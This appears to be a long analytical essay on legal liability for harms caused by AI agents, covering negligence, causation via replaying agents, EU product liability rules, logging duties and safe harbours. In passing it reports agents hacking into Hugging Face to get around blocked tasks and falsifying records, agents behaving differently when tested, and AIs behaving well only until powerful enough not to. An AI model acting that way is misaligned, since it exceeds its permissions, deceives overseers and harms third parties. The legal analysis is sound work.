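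Even if Company Y had been careless, Z might struggle to show that Y owed it a duty of care, because the two had no close relationship. Y could also argue that nobody would expect a booking assistant to commit a serious computer crime. Some members replied that everyone knows agents behave unexpectedly, so whoever builds or uses one has accepted the risk. The group saw that this solves the problem only if somebody defines the type of harm.

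Two months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while trying to get past impossible tasks. A court could now more easily find it foreseeable that a blocked agent might hack its way around an obstacle, at least if the developer had reason to know the agent was capable of it.

Under Company Y's terms of use, Alice remains responsible for whatever the agent does. If courts enforced such terms without limit, every firm could pass the risk along until it reached the user, who would bear the liability despite having little control over the agent. The terms cannot take away the rights of Z and the identity-theft victims, because they never agreed to the terms. But a right to sue does little for those victims if they cannot prove that anyone was careless.

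Most of the group thought existing law could deal with many cases involving agents, and the paper recommends no particular reform. Little case law has tested this view so far, and Solicitors Journal found no decided case directly about an AI agent's liability.

### Making the agent a legal person

Vicarious liability fails because software is not a legal person, so one solution would be to make it one. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating, in the long run, a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, which would be responsible for the damage they caused. In 2018 more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, and some critics suspected manufacturers would use it to escape responsibility. The Commission never proposed it, and in 2020 the Parliament said AI systems did not need legal personality.

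Legal personality does not have to imply that an AI has feelings or rights like a human's. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) distinguishes people, whose status the law recognises because of what they are, from companies, whose status the law invents because it is useful. The paper finds that the law treats AI as an object wherever it has addressed the question. Idaho and Utah have gone further and passed statutes that deny AI personhood (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026, *Operational Agency*).

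Arbel and colleagues propose a type of company called an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, which would own property, make contracts and be sued in its own name. Identifiable humans would own it, but AI agents would run it. The agents would need a secure digital certificate to act on its behalf, so anyone could trace contracts and payments back to the company and its owners.

The proposal addresses how to tell agents apart, a problem that ordinary liability rules tend to ignore. Agents can copy themselves, work in groups and disappear when a task is finished. About 700 agents took part in the Hugging Face attack, and it is not obvious whether to count them as 700 wrongdoers or one. All of them belonged to OpenAI, so it was clear which company to sue. That might have been uncertain if agents from several firms had cooperated.

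Arbel and colleagues also expect A-corps to behave better than unregulated agents. The agents in charge would need the company's money and computing power to achieve their goals, and the company would lose both in damages if it caused accidents. Those agents would therefore have a reason to take precautions and check the agents working under them. Badly run A-corps would go out of business.

An A-corp could, however, leave victims worse off. If the owner of the scheduling agent put it in a company with almost no money, the heart patient's family might win its case and collect nothing. Mukherjee and Chang's history of legal fictions describes a similar limit in Roman law, under which a master who let a slave manage a fund was generally liable for the slave's dealings only up to the value of that fund. Arbel and colleagues would let courts hold the human owners responsible when they could reasonably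 have prevented the harm, but that again depends on what the owners could foresee.

The incentives may also fail. An agent that runs for one night and then shuts down has little reason to care about a company's future. The article itself considers the objections that AIs might behave well only until they had enough power not to, and that A-corps could gradually shift wealth and power away from people.

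Mukherjee and Chang would not give agents legal personality, but would use their behaviour as evidence about the people behind them. A court would examine which goals an agent pursued, what it could predict and which safety features it had, and infer what its makers and users had intended, foreseen and guarded against. If the scheduling agent had no check against moving urgent patients, that would count against the companies that built it. This approach keeps people and companies as the defendants, but it requires detailed records of what the agent did, which the defendants usually hold.

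## Proving what caused the harm

To win a negligence claim, the heart patient's family has to prove that someone's carelessness caused his death. English and American courts usually ask whether he would have lived if the defendant had not been careless (the "but for" test). In a civil case, the family must show that this is more likely than not, meaning a probability above 50%.

Suppose the company that adapted the agent for hospitals told it to keep operating theatres as full as possible. A careful company would have left this instruction out, because short routine operations fill a day more neatly than one long heart operation. The family has to show that the agent probably would not have moved the patient without the instruction, and that he probably would have survived if he had kept his place on the original list.

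A claim can fail on the medical evidence alone. In *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a doctor sent a sick night watchman home without examining him, and the man died of arsenic poisoning. The judge found the doctor negligent, but the man's widow lost because treatment would have come too late to save him.

### Why the evidence runs out

Opacity makes it hard to prove that the instruction changed the ranking on the list, because neither the model's parameters nor the agent's written reasons reliably show whether it did. Opacity can also hide what happened next. If other software gave away the patient's intensive-care bed, the hospital may not know whether it did so because of the new list or because of a second emergency.

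Causation is also hard to prove because an agent can rank the same patients differently on two runs. If an expert deletes the instruction, reruns the agent once and sees the patient keep his place, the result may be due to chance. The bed software may vary in the same way.

By the time a lawyer gets involved, the developer may have replaced the model, and the agent's memory may contain months of new entries. An expert who tests the agent would then be testing a different system from the one in use at the time. If the bed software has changed too, nobody can check whether the patient would still have lost his bed.

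When several systems interact, each firm can blame another. The agent may have ranked the patient low because a different program gave it the wrong diagnosis. The chain of causes grows longer when agents create other agents. Mukherjee and Chang imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates a team of smaller agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user's request was too general to count as an instruction to copy anything, and nobody can sue the agents. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts draw a graph of the people, firms and AI systems involved and trace the copying back through it to human choices. This would help organise the evidence, but courts would still need records showing which system influenced which.

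### Running the night again

Experts can rerun software after an accident, which they can't do with most other causes. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce relies on this in its July 2026 statement. According to Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026), the Taskforce expects experts to review an AI system's prompts and generate different scenarios to test how the system reached its output. A&O Shearman mentions simulations that compare different inputs or guardrails (limits that stop a system from acting harmfully).

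Suppose an expert restores the scheduling agent as it was on the night, with the same patient records. She runs it 10,000 times with the disputed instruction and 10,000 times without it. With the instruction, the agent ranks the heart patient dangerously low in 400 runs, or 4%. Without it, the agent does so in 100 runs, or 1%. About 100 of the 400 low rankings would therefore have happened anyway, and the instruction accounts for the other 300:

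(4 − 1) / 4 = 0.75

There is a 75% chance that the instruction caused the low ranking, which is enough in a civil case. This probability exceeds 50% whenever the disputed design more than doubles the rate of harm. Some courts reason the same way about toxic chemicals when studies show that exposure doubled the risk of a disease.

This reasoning gives all-or-nothing results. If the instruction had raised the rate only from 1% to 1.5%, it would account for a third of the low rankings, yet every family would lose, because each low ranking would probably have happened without it. At 4%, every family could prove this link, including the quarter whose relatives the agent would have ranked low anyway.

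The replay covers only the ranking, so the family still needs doctors to say whether the patient would have survived with timely surgery. Suppose the doctors put his chance of survival at 60%. Courts normally treat a past fact as certain once someone has proved it more likely than not, so a judge who decides the two questions separately would find for the family. But if the two probabilities are independent, the chance that the instruction caused the patient's death is 0.75 × 0.60, or only 45%. The company's lawyer would therefore want the judge to treat causation as a single question.

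### When a replay misleads

With 100 runs of each version, rates of 4% and 1% would mean four low rankings with the instruction and one without it. If the instruction made no difference, at least four of five low rankings would still fall in the runs with the instruction nearly one time in five. With 10,000 runs of each version, the range around the 75% is much narrower, from about 69% to 80%.

The expert also has to change only the disputed design. If the version without the instruction runs on a newer model, the improvement may come from the newer model. Deleting an instruction is easy, but testing a choice made in training may require training a second model. That is expensive, and the second model may differ from the first in other ways.

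The result can also depend on where the replay starts. Suppose the instruction led the agent to write "heart case can wait" in its notes at 9 p.m., and the agent then drew up the list at 2 a.m. If the expert starts both versions at 2 a.m. with those notes in place, both will probably rank the patient low, and the instruction will look harmless.

The other systems are harder to restore than the agent. Once the agent takes a step it did not take on the night, the recorded replies from the bed and staffing software no longer fit, and someone has to simulate new ones. The agent may also behave more carefully if it recognises that it is being tested.

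Even a sound replay can understate the effect of a design, because subtracting one rate from the other is accurate only if the instruction never prevented a low ranking. The instruction might, for example, have made the agent check its work more often and so prevented every low ranking that would have happened without it, while causing new ones in 4% of runs. The rates would still be 4% and 1%, but the instruction would have caused every low ranking in the version that included it. The 75% is therefore a minimum, and a replay that shows less than a doubling does not prove that a design was harmless.

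### Inferring carelessness and shifting the burden

The family may be unable to run a replay, because the developer owns the old model and may have deleted it. Courts have long had ways to help claimants who lack evidence. In the English case *Byrne v Boadle* (1863), a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window onto a passer-by, who could not say what had gone wrong inside. The court inferred negligence from the accident itself, because barrels do not usually fall out of windows when people take care. Lawyers call this *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". Traditionally, it applies only if the accident is of a kind that rarely happens without carelessness and the defendant controlled whatever caused it.

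AI agents make mistakes even when everyone takes care, so a bad ranking is weaker evidence of carelessness than a falling barrel. Several firms also share control of the agent. California's supreme court relaxed the requirement of control in *Ybarra v. Spangard* (1944), in which a man woke from an appendix operation with an injured shoulder. Because he had been unconscious, the court called on all the doctors and nurses in charge of him to explain what had happened. The heart patient's family could make a similar argument against the developer, the company that adapted the agent and the hospital. But these firms may not know why the agent acted as it did, whereas a nurse can describe her own actions.

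In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the same court shifted the burden of proof to the defendants. Two hunters carelessly fired their shotguns towards a companion, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. The pellet could have come from either gun, so there was a 50% chance that each hunter had fired it, just short of the civil standard of proof. The court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so the court held both liable.

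The same problem could arise if AI agents from two firms can both edit the surgery list through a shared login, and one of them moves the heart patient. If both firms carelessly let their agents move urgent cases unchecked, a court could require each firm to prove that its agent did not move the patient. The family would not get this help if only one firm had been careless, because both hunters in *Summers* were careless.

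### Material contribution in English law

The Taskforce's final statement discusses another alternative to the "but for" test, called material contribution to damage. Mishcon de Reya explain that it applies when several parties each breach a duty of care and contribute to a single harm, but no individual contribution was necessary or sufficient to cause it.

Suppose three careless firms run separate programs, and each program delays a patient's surgery by four hours. The patient could have survived a delay of seven hours, but the total is twelve. Each firm can truthfully argue that without its program the delay would still have been eight hours and he would still have died. None of them caused his death under the "but for" test, but all three could be liable under the material contribution approach.

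*What's new in the UKJT's final legal statement on civil liability* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) describes the Taskforce's example of two waste plants, one run by people and the other by AI. Both carelessly discharge the same amount into a river, and together they push pollution above a threshold. If neither discharge could exceed the threshold alone, the ordinary test may be enough, since removing either one would keep the river below it. The material contribution approach becomes important when a third polluter adds enough that the river would exceed the threshold even if one of the two plants had discharged nothing.

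The Taskforce also points to *Fairchild* (2002), in which several employers had carelessly exposed workers to asbestos and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer it causes. Scientific evidence could not show whose asbestos was responsible, so the House of Lords accepted proof that each employer had materially increased the risk. A&O Shearman notes that courts have not applied this approach outside personal injury. It may also suit AI less well than it seems to, because an expert with the right records can rerun an agent, which is impossible with the growth of a tumour. A court might therefore reserve *Fairchild* for cases in which the agent cannot be rerun.

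The Taskforce suggests that if a replay is impossible because the defendant kept no records, courts could draw inferences against the defendant or treat the claimant's evidence more benevolently. The Court of Appeal did this in *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet* (2010) for a man with hearing loss whose employer had failed to measure the noise on its ships.

Overall, the Taskforce considers the problems of proving causation "neither more severe nor different in kind" from those in other fields. This is plausible when good records exist and an expert can rerun the system. The Taskforce is less confident about more autonomous agents. According to A&O Shearman, it concedes that courts may struggle to hold AI providers liable unless tort law develops.

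### Disclosure and presumptions in the EU

The EU has changed the rules of proof by legislation. Its revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, even if they were careful. A claimant therefore does not have to link her injury to anyone's careless conduct, but she still has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it.

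Article 9 helps claimants get evidence that only the defendant holds. Once a claimant has presented enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the defendant must, at her request, disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets. They can also require the defendant to present the evidence in an easily understood form, which matters because a family could do little with a million lines of raw logs.

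Under Article 10, a court presumes that a product was defective in any of three situations:

- The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this sort of damage.
- The product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use.

A malfunction is obvious when a bottle explodes, but hard to spot when a surgery list is in the wrong order, because the list looks like any other. If the claimant establishes a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage. For example, a death from delayed surgery is typical of a tendency to rank urgent patients too low.

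Another presumption applies when a claimant still faces "excessive difficulties" after disclosure, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity. If she shows that a defect or a causal link is likely, the court must presume it. This looks circular in a country where claimants only ever have to show that a fact is likely. It helps more in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact rather than just find it probable. Manufacturers can rebut all these presumptions, for instance with medical evidence that the patient would have died anyway.

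Only people can claim under these rules, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use them. The rules apply only to claims against manufacturers and others in the supply chain, which normally excludes a hospital that merely uses an agent. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so a developer that kept no logs could argue that it has nothing to disclose.

The Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The original text said 9 December, but the EU corrected it in May. All 27 member states have to write the Directive into national law by 9 December. With less than four months left, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Twelve states had drafts, and Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no publicly known progress. Germany's parliament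 passed its law on 8 October. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reports that Austria still had no government bill before parliament on 4 December. If a state is late, a victim generally cannot enforce the Directive directly against a private company, though national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can.

The rules may also differ between states that have adopted the Directive. LexBlog's *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules* (2025) reports that Denmark's draft would let courts order a defendant to compile new documents from existing information. Finland's approach would let them order only a clearer presentation of existing evidence, with no fines for refusing. Reed Smith adds that Finland and Sweden propose a lower threshold than "excessive difficulties", which may conflict with the Directive's ban on stricter or looser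 national rules.

### What the withdrawn directive would have added

A separate AI Liability Directive would have helped people sue for carelessness. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*).

Under the proposal, a court would have presumed that a defendant's breach of a duty of care caused an AI system's output if it was reasonably likely that the breach had influenced the output. The claimant would first have had to prove the breach, that the duty was meant to prevent the damage, and that the output had led to the damage. For systems that the AI Act does not class as high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court considered the link between the breach and the output excessively difficult to prove. Courts could also have ordered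 firms to disclose evidence about high-risk systems before anyone had sued.

In the hospital example, the family would still have had to prove that someone was careless and that the patient died because of the new list. But they would not have had to prove that the instruction to fill the theatres caused the low ranking, and they could have used the presumption against the hospital as well as the manufacturers. Companies harmed by AI could also have used the presumption where national law allowed them to claim.

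In October 2026, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wants them to cover the testing and development of AI, which is where the attack on Hugging Face began. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. The Act imposes safety duties and fines but does not give injured people a right to compensation.

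### What a log has to record

A useful log lets an expert restore the situation the agent faced and follow what happened afterwards. For the heart patient's night, it would need to include the following:

| Record | Why an expert needs it |
|---|---|
| The exact model version, instructions and settings | To run the same agent and not its successor |
| Everything the agent read, including its memory and replies from other software | To start the replay from the same situation |
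| Each action, its time and which agent took it | To tell one firm's agent from another's |
| The limits in force and any human approval or override | To check which safeguards were working |
| What other systems and staff did next | To link the new list to the delay and the death |

Recording the model's version helps only if the developer also keeps the model. The log should come from separate software that the agent cannot alter, because some of OpenAI's agents falsified records during the Hugging Face attack.

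In many cars, an impact triggers an event data recorder to save a few seconds of data on speed and braking around the crash. There is no comparable trigger when an agent misranks a patient, and staff may not notice the error for hours, so the agent's log has to be continuous.

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This is meant to help firms identify risks and monitor their systems. For most systems, the Article does not list what the logs must contain. Developers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, a claimant has three years to sue after she learns of the damage, the defect and who is responsible. A firm could therefore lawfully delete the logs long before she goes to court.

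The logging duty does not apply yet. Stanciuc reports that amendments delayed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. Even then, the duties might not cover the scheduling agent. The Act classes emergency patient triage as high-risk, but an agent that only arranges planned surgery may not qualify unless it counts as a medical device that needs outside approval.

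## What counts as reasonable care when nobody is watching

The heart patient's family must prove breach, meaning a lack of reasonable care, as well as what caused his death. Nobody was reading the list that night, so a court has to examine earlier choices about how to build the agent, what to use it for and whether to leave it unattended.

### A barge with nobody aboard

The best-known American test of breach comes from a case about an absent operator. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a tug's crew carelessly adjusted mooring lines in New York Harbor, and a barge called the *Anna C* broke loose. It drifted against a tanker, whose propeller tore a hole in the barge's hull, and it sank with its cargo of flour. The barge's attendant had been ashore for 21 hours. If he had been aboard, he could have reported the leak in time for nearby tugs to pump the barge out.

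Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability that she would break away (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Omitting a precaution is careless if:

B < P × L

The harbour was crowded with wartime traffic, so Hand concluded that the owner should have kept someone aboard during daylight working hours. Few precautions prevent every accident, so the burden of each has to be compared with the share of the expected harm it would prevent.

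Suppose a group of hospitals uses the scheduling agent for 100,000 decisions a year. One decision in 100,000 is a fatal error, and each death counts as a loss of $5 million. An automatic monitor, meaning software that checks the agent's changes and can block them, would cost $200,000 a year and catch half of the fatal errors. The harm it would prevent each year is:

100,000 × 1/100,000 × 50% × $5 million = $2.5 million

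Leaving out the monitor is therefore careless. The monitor is worth its cost unless the agent makes fewer than about 8 fatal errors per 10 million decisions, or one death every twelve and a half years for this group.

The burden includes any harm the monitor causes, as well as its price. If the monitor often blocked sensible changes and the delays did $2.4 million of harm a year to other patients, the group could reasonably do without it.

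Buying a good monitor may not be enough, because $2.5 million of expected harm remains. If night nurses could catch four-fifths of the remaining errors for $600,000 a year, they would prevent another $2 million of harm, and the group should employ them too. A second team at the same price that caught half of the errors still left would prevent only $250,000 of harm, so a careful group could refuse to pay for it.

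*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) says this definition of negligence is debated, and expects developers to argue that even large risks from AI agents are small compared with the benefits. But that argument treats the value of the whole technology as B, which in Hand's formula is the burden of one precaution. A hospital that adds a monitor keeps nearly all the benefits of its agent, so the overall benefits matter only if the family argues that the hospital should not have used an agent at all.

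Jurors rarely do this arithmetic, and many people object to putting a price on a life. English judges weigh the same considerations without a formula.

### When nobody knows the error rate

Firms seldom know that their agent's fatal error rate is, say, one in 100,000 decisions. Running 3,000 tests without a fatal error rules out only rates above about 1 in 1,000. The monitor breaks even at a rate of about 1 in 1.25 million, so a developer would need about 3.75 million clean tests to be 95% confident that it is not worth buying.

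A risk can exist even when its rate is unknown. Suppose the hospital group thinks there is a 90% chance that the agent never makes a fatal error and a 10% chance that it makes one per 100,000 decisions. The monitor would then prevent an average of $250,000 of harm a year, which is still more than it costs. The group could therefore be careless to omit the monitor even if it believes the agent is probably safe.

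Testing is also a precaution. If a $50,000 trial on old patient records would probably have revealed the problem, skipping it was careless. A court that cannot establish the error rate can therefore ask whether the defendant ran the tests a careful firm would have, and whether it acted on the results. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects courts to take a similar approach to software that has learned its own behaviour, looking at the data the developer trained it on and how the developer tested its outputs.

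The Taskforce adds that a claim may fail if a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure hard to predict. This is compatible with the rule that only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. A family can show that a fatal delay was foreseeable and still lose if no sensible precaution would have stopped the particular failure that caused it. The defence is weaker if a general safeguard that was easy to add, such as a block on moving urgent patients, would have prevented the delay however the error arose.

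In its *FLI AI Liability Position Paper* (2022), the Future of Life Institute doubts that courts can set the right level of care, because judges are likely to know less than developers about the technology and its risks. Developers also hold most of the numbers needed to apply Hand's formula. A jury may overestimate the risk if it sees only the accident, or underestimate it if it sees only the developer's tests.

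### Building, using and leaving alone

A bad outcome can follow when someone carelessly builds the agent, chooses its task, or removes the operator without a substitute. A firm that avoided one of these failures may still have committed another.

The company that adapted the scheduling agent may have built it badly, for instance by letting it move urgent patients freely. Under his "Reasonable Agent Standard", Yao would judge developers by whether they built in specific features, including logs and enforced checks such as asking the user to confirm serious steps. An auditor can verify these features without knowing the error rate. However, a request for confirmation at 2 a.m. does not protect anyone if the agent proceeds without an answer. Yao accepts that autonomous modes complicate matters, and suggests that a user who gives an informed and specific waiver of the checks might bear more of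 the fault, but the heart patient gave no such waiver.

A well-built agent can also be wrong for the job. Software that schedules dental check-ups safely may be unsuitable for scheduling heart surgery, where a delay is more likely to cause harm. If the developer warned against such use and a hospital went ahead anyway, the carelessness is mainly the hospital's.

Removing the operator can be careless even if the agent and its task stay the same. Suppose nurses used to read every new list and caught 80% of the fatal errors, which left $1 million of expected harm a year. The hospitals then stop the checks, which saves $600,000 but raises the expected harm to $5 million. The agent's error rate hasn't changed, but it was tolerable only because of the checks. The owner of the *Anna C* made a similar mistake. A substitute need not be a person, so the monitor might justify removing some of the nurses'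 checks, though in this example it catches fewer errors than they did.

The hospitals might reply that the agent still makes fewer mistakes than the clerks it replaced. Mihailis Diamantis proposed a standard based on that comparison in 2025. As *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes it, an AI would be reasonable if it caused less harm than the weighted average of all the people and AI systems doing the same task. Suppose clerks make 60% of such decisions and cause 3 deaths per 100,000, while AI agents make the other 40% and cause 1 death per 100,000. The average, weighted by share of decisions, is 2.2, so an agent that causes 1.5 deaths per 100,000 would pass. If AI agents later make 90% of the decisions and both rates stay the same, the average falls to 1.2 and the same agent would fail.

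Diamantis's test gets stricter as AI spreads, and a court can apply it without understanding how an agent works. But an agent that causes 1 death per 100,000 passes easily, even if its owner refused to buy a monitor that would have prevented half of those deaths. The test would work better as evidence of reasonable care than as the whole standard.

### What the UK Taskforce expects of each party

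The Taskforce's July 2026 statement starts with the person using the AI. A radiologist owes a patient the same duty of care whether she reads a scan by eye or with software. Duties are less certain further up the supply chain. A&O Shearman explain that the developer of a specialised tool may owe a duty if it should have known that the tool's errors were likely, harmful and hard for radiologists to spot. The company that adapted the scheduling agent is in a similar position, because the agent's mistakes are also hard to spot.

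The Taskforce thinks the developer of a general-purpose model is unlikely to owe a duty for uses that were unforeseeable or insufficiently tested. Companies that adapt such models may therefore be liable to the people their tools injure but unable to recover the money from the developer under their contract, a position A&O Shearman call the "squeezed middle".

A company that sends out safety updates may also be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. This seems to punish responsible behaviour, but A&O Shearman doubt many firms will stop updating their software. Leaving a known fault in place makes accidents more likely, and would be evidence of carelessness if a court found that the company had a duty anyway.

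More autonomy increases the deployer's exposure to liability as well as the developer's. The Taskforce, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, considers it "highly likely that a developer and/or deployer" would be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Much depends on how closely somebody supervised the system, or should have. A hospital that switched the agent on overnight therefore cannot assume that the agent's autonomy shifts liability to someone else.

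To decide whether a defendant was careful, courts would examine the testing, the choice of model and whether it was reasonable to use AI at all. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce expects courts to find professionals negligent for failing to investigate a new system before using it, or for failing to oversee its outputs. Its January 2026 draft recognised that autonomous systems are hard to investigate and monitor, according to HSF Kramer's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce consults on draft legal statement on liability*. Courts might respond by expecting less of professionals, or by deciding that the professionals should not have used AI. The second response is more natural when a mistake could kill someone and nobody can check for it in time.

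Failing to use AI may also be careless. The Taskforce's example is a radiologist who ignores a system that is very good at finding tumours. In its response to the draft, *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), the Association of Personal Injury Lawyers, which represents claimants' lawyers, found this too simple and argued that a tool becomes part of the required standard only after large studies have shown its benefit and clinical guidelines recommend it. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that superior accuracy creates a duty to use a tool only if institutions have also endorsed it and doctors understand enough about it to make an informed judgment. On her view, a doctor could refuse to use an opaque system without being careless, even if it outperformed the doctor.

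### Whether existing English law is enough

Courts may well take the statement seriously. Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports the Taskforce's claim that English judges adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts. Matthew Lavy, who led the drafting, told the Law Gazette that his team described the present law and avoided giving an opinion on what it should be. The Taskforce can therefore be right that English law has an answer to each case, even if the victim often gets nothing.

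Lavy acknowledged a gap where AI causes harm although the decision to use it was reasonable. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) gives the example of a hospital clinician who reasonably relies on a tool that gives a wrong answer. She has not breached her duty, so the patient has to look for another defendant. An NHS trust's non-delegable duty may help, but a patient of an independent practitioner may have only the tool's developer to sue. Strict liability for defective products probably does not cover software sold on its own. According to Freshfields, the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, has also warned of "liability gaps" and called the duties of firms in the AI supply chain "presently unclear".

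The injury lawyers' association objects that when nobody knows how courts will treat the evidence, a law firm takes a large financial risk by accepting a case, so many injured people will struggle to find a lawyer. A flexible legal principle is little help to them if they cannot get to court. The Law Gazette reported in March 2026 that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, also wants it to be easier to prove what caused the harm and who should pay.

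The Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, reached the harsher conclusion that the law of England and Wales gives "no meaningful protection" against the harms AI assistants cause, according to MLex's *UK law inadequate for protection against advanced AI assistants, study finds* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *UK laws do not provide effective protection from chatbot harms* describes one of the study's four scenarios, in which an assistant gradually makes a user's political views more intolerant. Negligence law has never offered much protection against that kind of harm, so the study is weaker evidence about physical injuries such as the heart patient's.

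### Custom, company policies and technical standards

Judges and jurors who cannot assess a precaution themselves often ask what other firms do. According to a report on American tort law quoted by the blog barnoldlaw (2024), AI developers may greatly increase their exposure to liability if they do not match the industry's leading safety practices. If competitors routinely use a safeguard, a developer would struggle to argue that it was unknown or too expensive.

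Following industry custom is a less reliable defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm off New Jersey. Working radios would have let the crews hear weather warnings, but most tug owners did not supply them. Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable anyway, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices". Mukherjee and Chang apply this to AI, arguing that companies with safety logs and risk assessments have a duty to act on them, whatever their competitors do.

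English law gives professional custom more weight. Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* explains that under *Bolam* (1957), professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their profession accepts. Under *Bolitho* (1998), that body's opinion must also withstand logical analysis. A hospital therefore could not defend unsupervised scheduling just by pointing to other hospitals that do it, if none of them could explain how they protect urgent patients.

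A company's own safety policy can also become evidence. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts will probably consider both what AI firms do, including practices revealed only under subpoena, and the risk-management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency. If a developer promised to monitor its agents and did not, the promise suggests that it knew about the danger and thought monitoring was feasible. But American courts generally do not treat a company's internal rules as the legal standard, since that would reward firms for promising little.

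Technical standards would give courts a more neutral measure, but many fields lack them. The Legal Services Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services* found that almost no standards are written for AI tools that give consumers legal help, and that 58% of the existing standards that might apply are non-binding guidance. Professional bodies are starting to fill these gaps. Mishcon de Reya expects the Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors' AI guidance to influence how courts judge surveyors.

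Legislators could impose a duty of care by statute. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a US Senate draft would do so for AI firms and override state AI laws. Such a law would stop developers from arguing that they owed no duty, but courts would still have to decide what a careful developer does.

### The case for and against a safe harbour

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a firm from liability if it meets a stated standard. Firms therefore know before an accident what they have to do, whereas without the rule a jury decides afterwards what they should have done, knowing that someone died. A safe harbour can also reward firms for letting outsiders inspect their systems.

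In 2026 the Illinois General Assembly considered a broad version, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*. It would protect developers of the most powerful models from liability for "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of property damage. The harm would have to involve a weapon of mass destruction, or an AI acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a safety protocol and a transparency report, follow the protocol before release, and not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly.

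Merely careless developers would therefore escape liability for the largest disasters. The family of one heart patient could still sue, but the families of 100 people killed by an agent's criminal conduct might not be able to. The bill also lists topics for the protocol without setting a minimum level of safety, and it requires developers to follow the protocol only before release to be protected. A developer could write a weak protocol, follow it, and then neglect to monitor its agents once customers were using them.

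Tolomia (2026) reported in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that OpenAI supported the bill. PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* quotes the lawyer Elena Gurevich, who warned that the bill would reduce liability to "compliance rituals". The state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee on 22 May, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*.

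Independent inspection could make a safe harbour more demanding. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) describes a scheme in which firms would volunteer for certification by outside experts and receive some protection from liability in return. California's legislature passed SB 813, a bill to set up such verifiers, on 30 August 2026 (ISE Magazine's *California Legislature Passes AI Safety Bill Establishing Independent Verification Framework* describes its aims). Fathom (2026), which promotes the idea, reports that Virginia has ordered a study of it. Inspectors can check more than a published promise, but they too may miss failures that nobody has seen before, and firms may favour the least demanding verifier.

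Any fixed standard also weakens the incentive to do more than it requires. If the standard does not mention the $200,000 monitor, a hospital group fully protected from liability saves money by leaving it out, even though Hand's formula would require it. Standards for AI agents would need frequent revision to avoid this.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a safe harbour only for harms that arise when users misuse a model, which would not cover the heart patient's death. It also considers a milder alternative for all tort claims, a rebuttable presumption that a certified firm took reasonable care. The heart patient's family could try to rebut it with evidence that the firm knew its agent misranked urgent patients and left out a cheap monitor. A presumption gives careful firms less certainty than immunity, but they keep a reason to fix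 dangers that the standard overlooks.

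## Liability without fault, insurance and compensation funds

Suppose the hospital group buys the monitor, keeps the night nurses and tests the agent well, but the agent ranks a heart patient too low and he dies. If the companies that built and adapted the agent were careful too, his family has no claim in negligence. The family would get compensation only if the law made someone pay without proof of carelessness, or if an insurer or a fund covered the loss.

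### What a defect is when every failure is different

Product liability depends on the state of the product, so a maker can be liable even if its staff worked carefully. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* sets out California's two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, taking into account whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost.

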